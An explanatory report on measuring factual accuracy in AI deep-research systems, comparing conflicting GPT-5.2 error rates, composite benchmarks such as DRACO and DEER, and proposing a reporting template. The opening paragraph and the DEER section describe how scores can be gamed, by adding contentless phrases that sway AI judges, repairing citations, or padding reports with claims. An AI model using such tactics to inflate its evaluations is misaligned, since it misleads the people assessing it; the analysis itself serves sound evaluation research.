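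Some ways of inflating a score exploit the judge rather than the formula. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) suggests testing for this by adding phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", and checking whether the score changes. Citation checks can have a similar weakness. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a program that checked and repaired references raised one system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9 and its total score from 68.9 to 81.8. A published review of the paper objects that the benchmark tests only whether the new references exist, not whether they support the text, and concludes that it is easy to game.

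### Why the figures for GPT-5.2 disagree

Published error rates for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, range from under 1% to over 40%. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reports that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers contained no errors when the model could search. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subject areas. *HalluHard* (2026), a test built from difficult conversations, gives much higher rates. The table adds results from the cryptocurrency questions and the citation checks. Every figure is for the model with search access.

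| Source | What the figure measures | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, system card | Hallucinations in five subject areas | Under 1% |
| Eswaran and colleagues | Claims that nothing the model retrieved supports | 1.55% |
| Eswaran and colleagues | Responses with outdated information or missing dates | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, announcement | Answers with at least one error | 6.1% |
| *HalluHard* | Hallucinations in difficult conversations | 38.2% |
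| Onweller and colleagues | Citations that fail the fact check | 41.2% |

Much of the gap between 1.55% and 41.2% could come from different definitions of failure. If GPT-5.2 takes a fact from one page and cites another, Eswaran and colleagues count the claim as grounded because they compare it with everything the model retrieved, while Onweller and colleagues count it as a failure because they look only at the cited page. The two studies also treat inferences differently. Eswaran and colleagues accept claims that follow from the retrieved material only by calculation or simple reasoning, and these made up 32.0% of GPT-5.2's claims. If a stricter checker rejected all of them, the failure rate would rise from 1.55% to 33.6%.

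The two studies' citation figures also seem to conflict because they measure different things. Eswaran and colleagues' 95.5% "citation preciseness" for GPT-5.2 is only the share of claims that come with a citation. The other study's 58.8% pass rate is the share of citations whose page supports the claim.

Some of the remaining differences arise because error rates can be measured per claim, per short answer or per long report. If a typical ChatGPT answer contains 10 claims and errors occur independently, a 6.1% error rate per answer implies that about 0.6% of claims are wrong. A report by the same model as long as 20 such answers would then have a 72% chance of containing at least one error.

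The tasks also differ. OpenAI used prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Onweller and colleagues asked for research reports, partly on questions whose answers are hard to find. Error rates can vary widely between tasks even when the model and test stay the same. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 with web search had a hallucination rate of 15.8% for coding and 52.6% for research questions. Search lowered the average rate from 53.8% to 38.2%, but the rate for legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

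The checks can also be wrong. OpenAI used other models to detect errors and warns that those models may have made mistakes. The rule that Onweller and colleagues use to assign citations probably inflates the failure rate they report. None of the six figures measures the share of false claims in a typical GPT-5.2 research report. Explaining the gap properly would require applying several of these checks to the same set of reports.

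### Scores that mix accuracy with other qualities

Many tests of deep research combine factual checks with ratings of depth and presentation. *DRACO* (2026), a test by Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on its users' requests. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria per task and gave each one a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. An AI judge decides which criteria a report meets. The score is

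Score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. Penalties are usually 10 to 25 points, but dangerous medical advice can cost 500, which would wipe out the score on most tasks.

About half of *DRACO*'s criteria (20.5 per task) concern factual accuracy. Of these, 20.1 are facts that the report should state, and only 0.4 are errors that it should avoid. If a task lists 20 facts worth 10 points each, a report that states 18 of them scores 90%, even if it also makes ten false claims that the experts did not anticipate. The accuracy criteria therefore measure something closer to coverage. They are also fixed, so those about current facts can go out of date.

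Systems with similar total scores can have different strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 with web search scored 59.8% and Gemini's deep research system scored 59.0%. Claude was ahead on accuracy (57.9% to 54.9%) and citations (56.2% to 51.5%), but Gemini made up most of the difference on presentation (87.1% to 73.8%). Claude is the better choice for someone who plans to rewrite the text anyway, since presentation matters less to them.

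Perplexity's own system came first with 70.5%. Taking the tasks from Perplexity's users may have favoured it, but having experts revise the roughly 45% of tasks on which it had scored above 90% worked against it. The judge also has a large effect on the scores. Perplexity's system scored 50.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes the ranking as stable across the judges, but this is true only of the top four systems. Further down, OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with the main judge and trailed it by 9.3 points with Sonnet 4.5.

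*DEER* checks the claims in each report, but the results have a limited effect on the report's overall score. Han and colleagues score each report out of 10 on seven dimensions and average them equally. Five dimensions cover request fulfilment, analysis, structure, style and ethics. The other two, "information integrity" and "information sufficiency", come from checking claims and citations.

| System | Information integrity | Overall score |
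| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 5.63 | 6.67 |
| OpenAI deep research | 7.14 | 6.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 deep research | 6.04 | 5.99 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 2.11 | 5.88 |

The main results label the model GPT-5, but according to an appendix, the runs used GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 without search comes within 0.11 points of Claude's deep research system in overall score, but its integrity score is about a third as high. Of the systems tested, GPT-5.2 with search has the best overall score, and OpenAI's deep research system has the best integrity score.

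The share of claims that the sources support appears to be one of five equal parts of the integrity score, so it makes up only 1/35 of the overall score. A drop in that share from 100% to 50% would alone lower the overall score by 0.14 points. The sufficiency score includes a part that rises by one point for every 15 supported claims, up to a maximum of 10 points at 136 claims. Going from 60 supported claims to 136 would add 0.21 points to the overall score. On these two measures alone, a system could raise its overall score by writing a much longer report with a much lower share of supported claims. In practice, other parts of the integrity score would probably fall too, and the 10-point maximum limits the gain from padding.

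### One number or several

A single score is most useful when someone has to choose one option, such as a company buying a research system. The company has to decide how much accuracy matters compared with coverage, whether or not it writes the weights down. A fixed formula makes that decision visible and applies the same weights to every product. It also makes it harder for a developer to publish only the rates on which its system does well. When a system is tracked over time, a single score makes a decline easy to spot, provided the questions and the judge stay the same.

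A profile of separate error rates is useful because users care about different errors. A lawyer may care most about stale claims, and a journalist about invented quotations. Separate rates can also be easier to judge. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues first had a language model rate reports from 1 to 5 on broad criteria, and its ratings agreed with people's less than half the time. When they instead used a different method for each quality, such as a checklist for coverage and a count of inconsistencies for logic, agreement rose to between 82% and 100%, depending on the quality.

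A profile also lets readers apply their own weights, which can change the ranking. Suppose two systems answer the same questions, each making 200 claims. System A makes 4 claims that were never true and 20 stale ones, while system B makes 14 that were never true and 6 stale ones.

| Weight of a stale claim (*w*) | System A | System B | Better score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88.0% | 90.0% | B |
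| 0.5 | 93.0% | 91.5% | A |
| 0 | 98.0% | 93.0% | A |

If each stale claim counts as *w* false claims, systems A and B have equal scores when 4 + 20*w* = 14 + 6*w*, which gives *w* ≈ 0.71. Publishing this crossover point is more informative than choosing a weight for the reader. A buyer who thinks a stale claim is about half as bad as a false one can choose A, and one who thinks they are equally bad can choose B. If one system has fewer errors of both kinds, it ranks better at any positive weight.

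It seems best to publish the counts and separate rates, and to add a single score only if the evaluator chose its formula before the test.

### A reporting template

The example entries describe the 200-claim report, with invented details where necessary.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System and dates | Product and version; report date 10 August 2026; evaluation date 20 August 2026 |
| Task and length | Market analysis; 20 pages |
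| Claim rule | One fact per claim; repeated claims merged |
| Checker | AI checker with human review; its sensitivity and specificity |
| Verdicts | 150 supported, 8 never true, 12 stale, 30 unverifiable, 0 undated |
| Share of correct claims | Between 75% and 90% |
| Stale rate | 12 of 52 settled claims about facts that had changed in the past three years (23%) |
| Citations | Accuracy, coverage and the number of pages that did not open |
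| Required facts | 30 of 40 stated correctly, including 14 of the 20 current ones |
| Serious errors | 2, with a sentence on each |
| Sampling | Number of reports, runs and claims checked, with the margin of error |
| Single score, if used | 90%, with equal weights for stale and never-true claims |

For a set of reports, the evaluator should also say whether each rate pools all the claims or averages the reports.

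### Testing whether a score predicts harm

A score can follow every rule in the template and still be a poor measure of what happens to people who rely on the report. In *DEER*, for example, Han and colleagues compared their AI judges' ratings with those of experts, who gave each of 45 reports an overall mark for quality. The average correlation was 0.75, close to the 0.81 between experts. But the experts spent an average of 1.5 hours on each report, enough to check only 18 claims at five minutes each. Their marks probably reflect how good a report seems to an informed reader, so a report with a well-hidden error could still get a high mark.

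Better evidence would come from an experiment in which readers use reports to make decisions with a known right answer, such as which supplier meets a legal requirement. The researchers would assign reports to readers at random and record how often they decide wrongly and how much harm each mistake would cause. If mistakes cause more harm among readers given low-scoring reports, the score predicts harm. It should also predict harm on new reports and subjects, and do so better than a simple count of errors. Readers should be able to follow the citations, because doing so could expose an invented claim more easily than an out-of-date one.

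The same experiment could replace guesses about *w* with a measurement. Each report would have three versions, identical except for one claim that is correct, stale or never true. Suppose 10% of readers decide wrongly with the correct version, 25% with the stale one and 30% with the false one. The stale claim adds 15 percentage points to the error rate and the false one adds 20, so *w* is 15/20, or 0.75. At that weight, systems A and B would have nearly equal scores of 90.5% and 90.75%. *w* might well differ between medical and financial decisions, in which case each would need its own weight.
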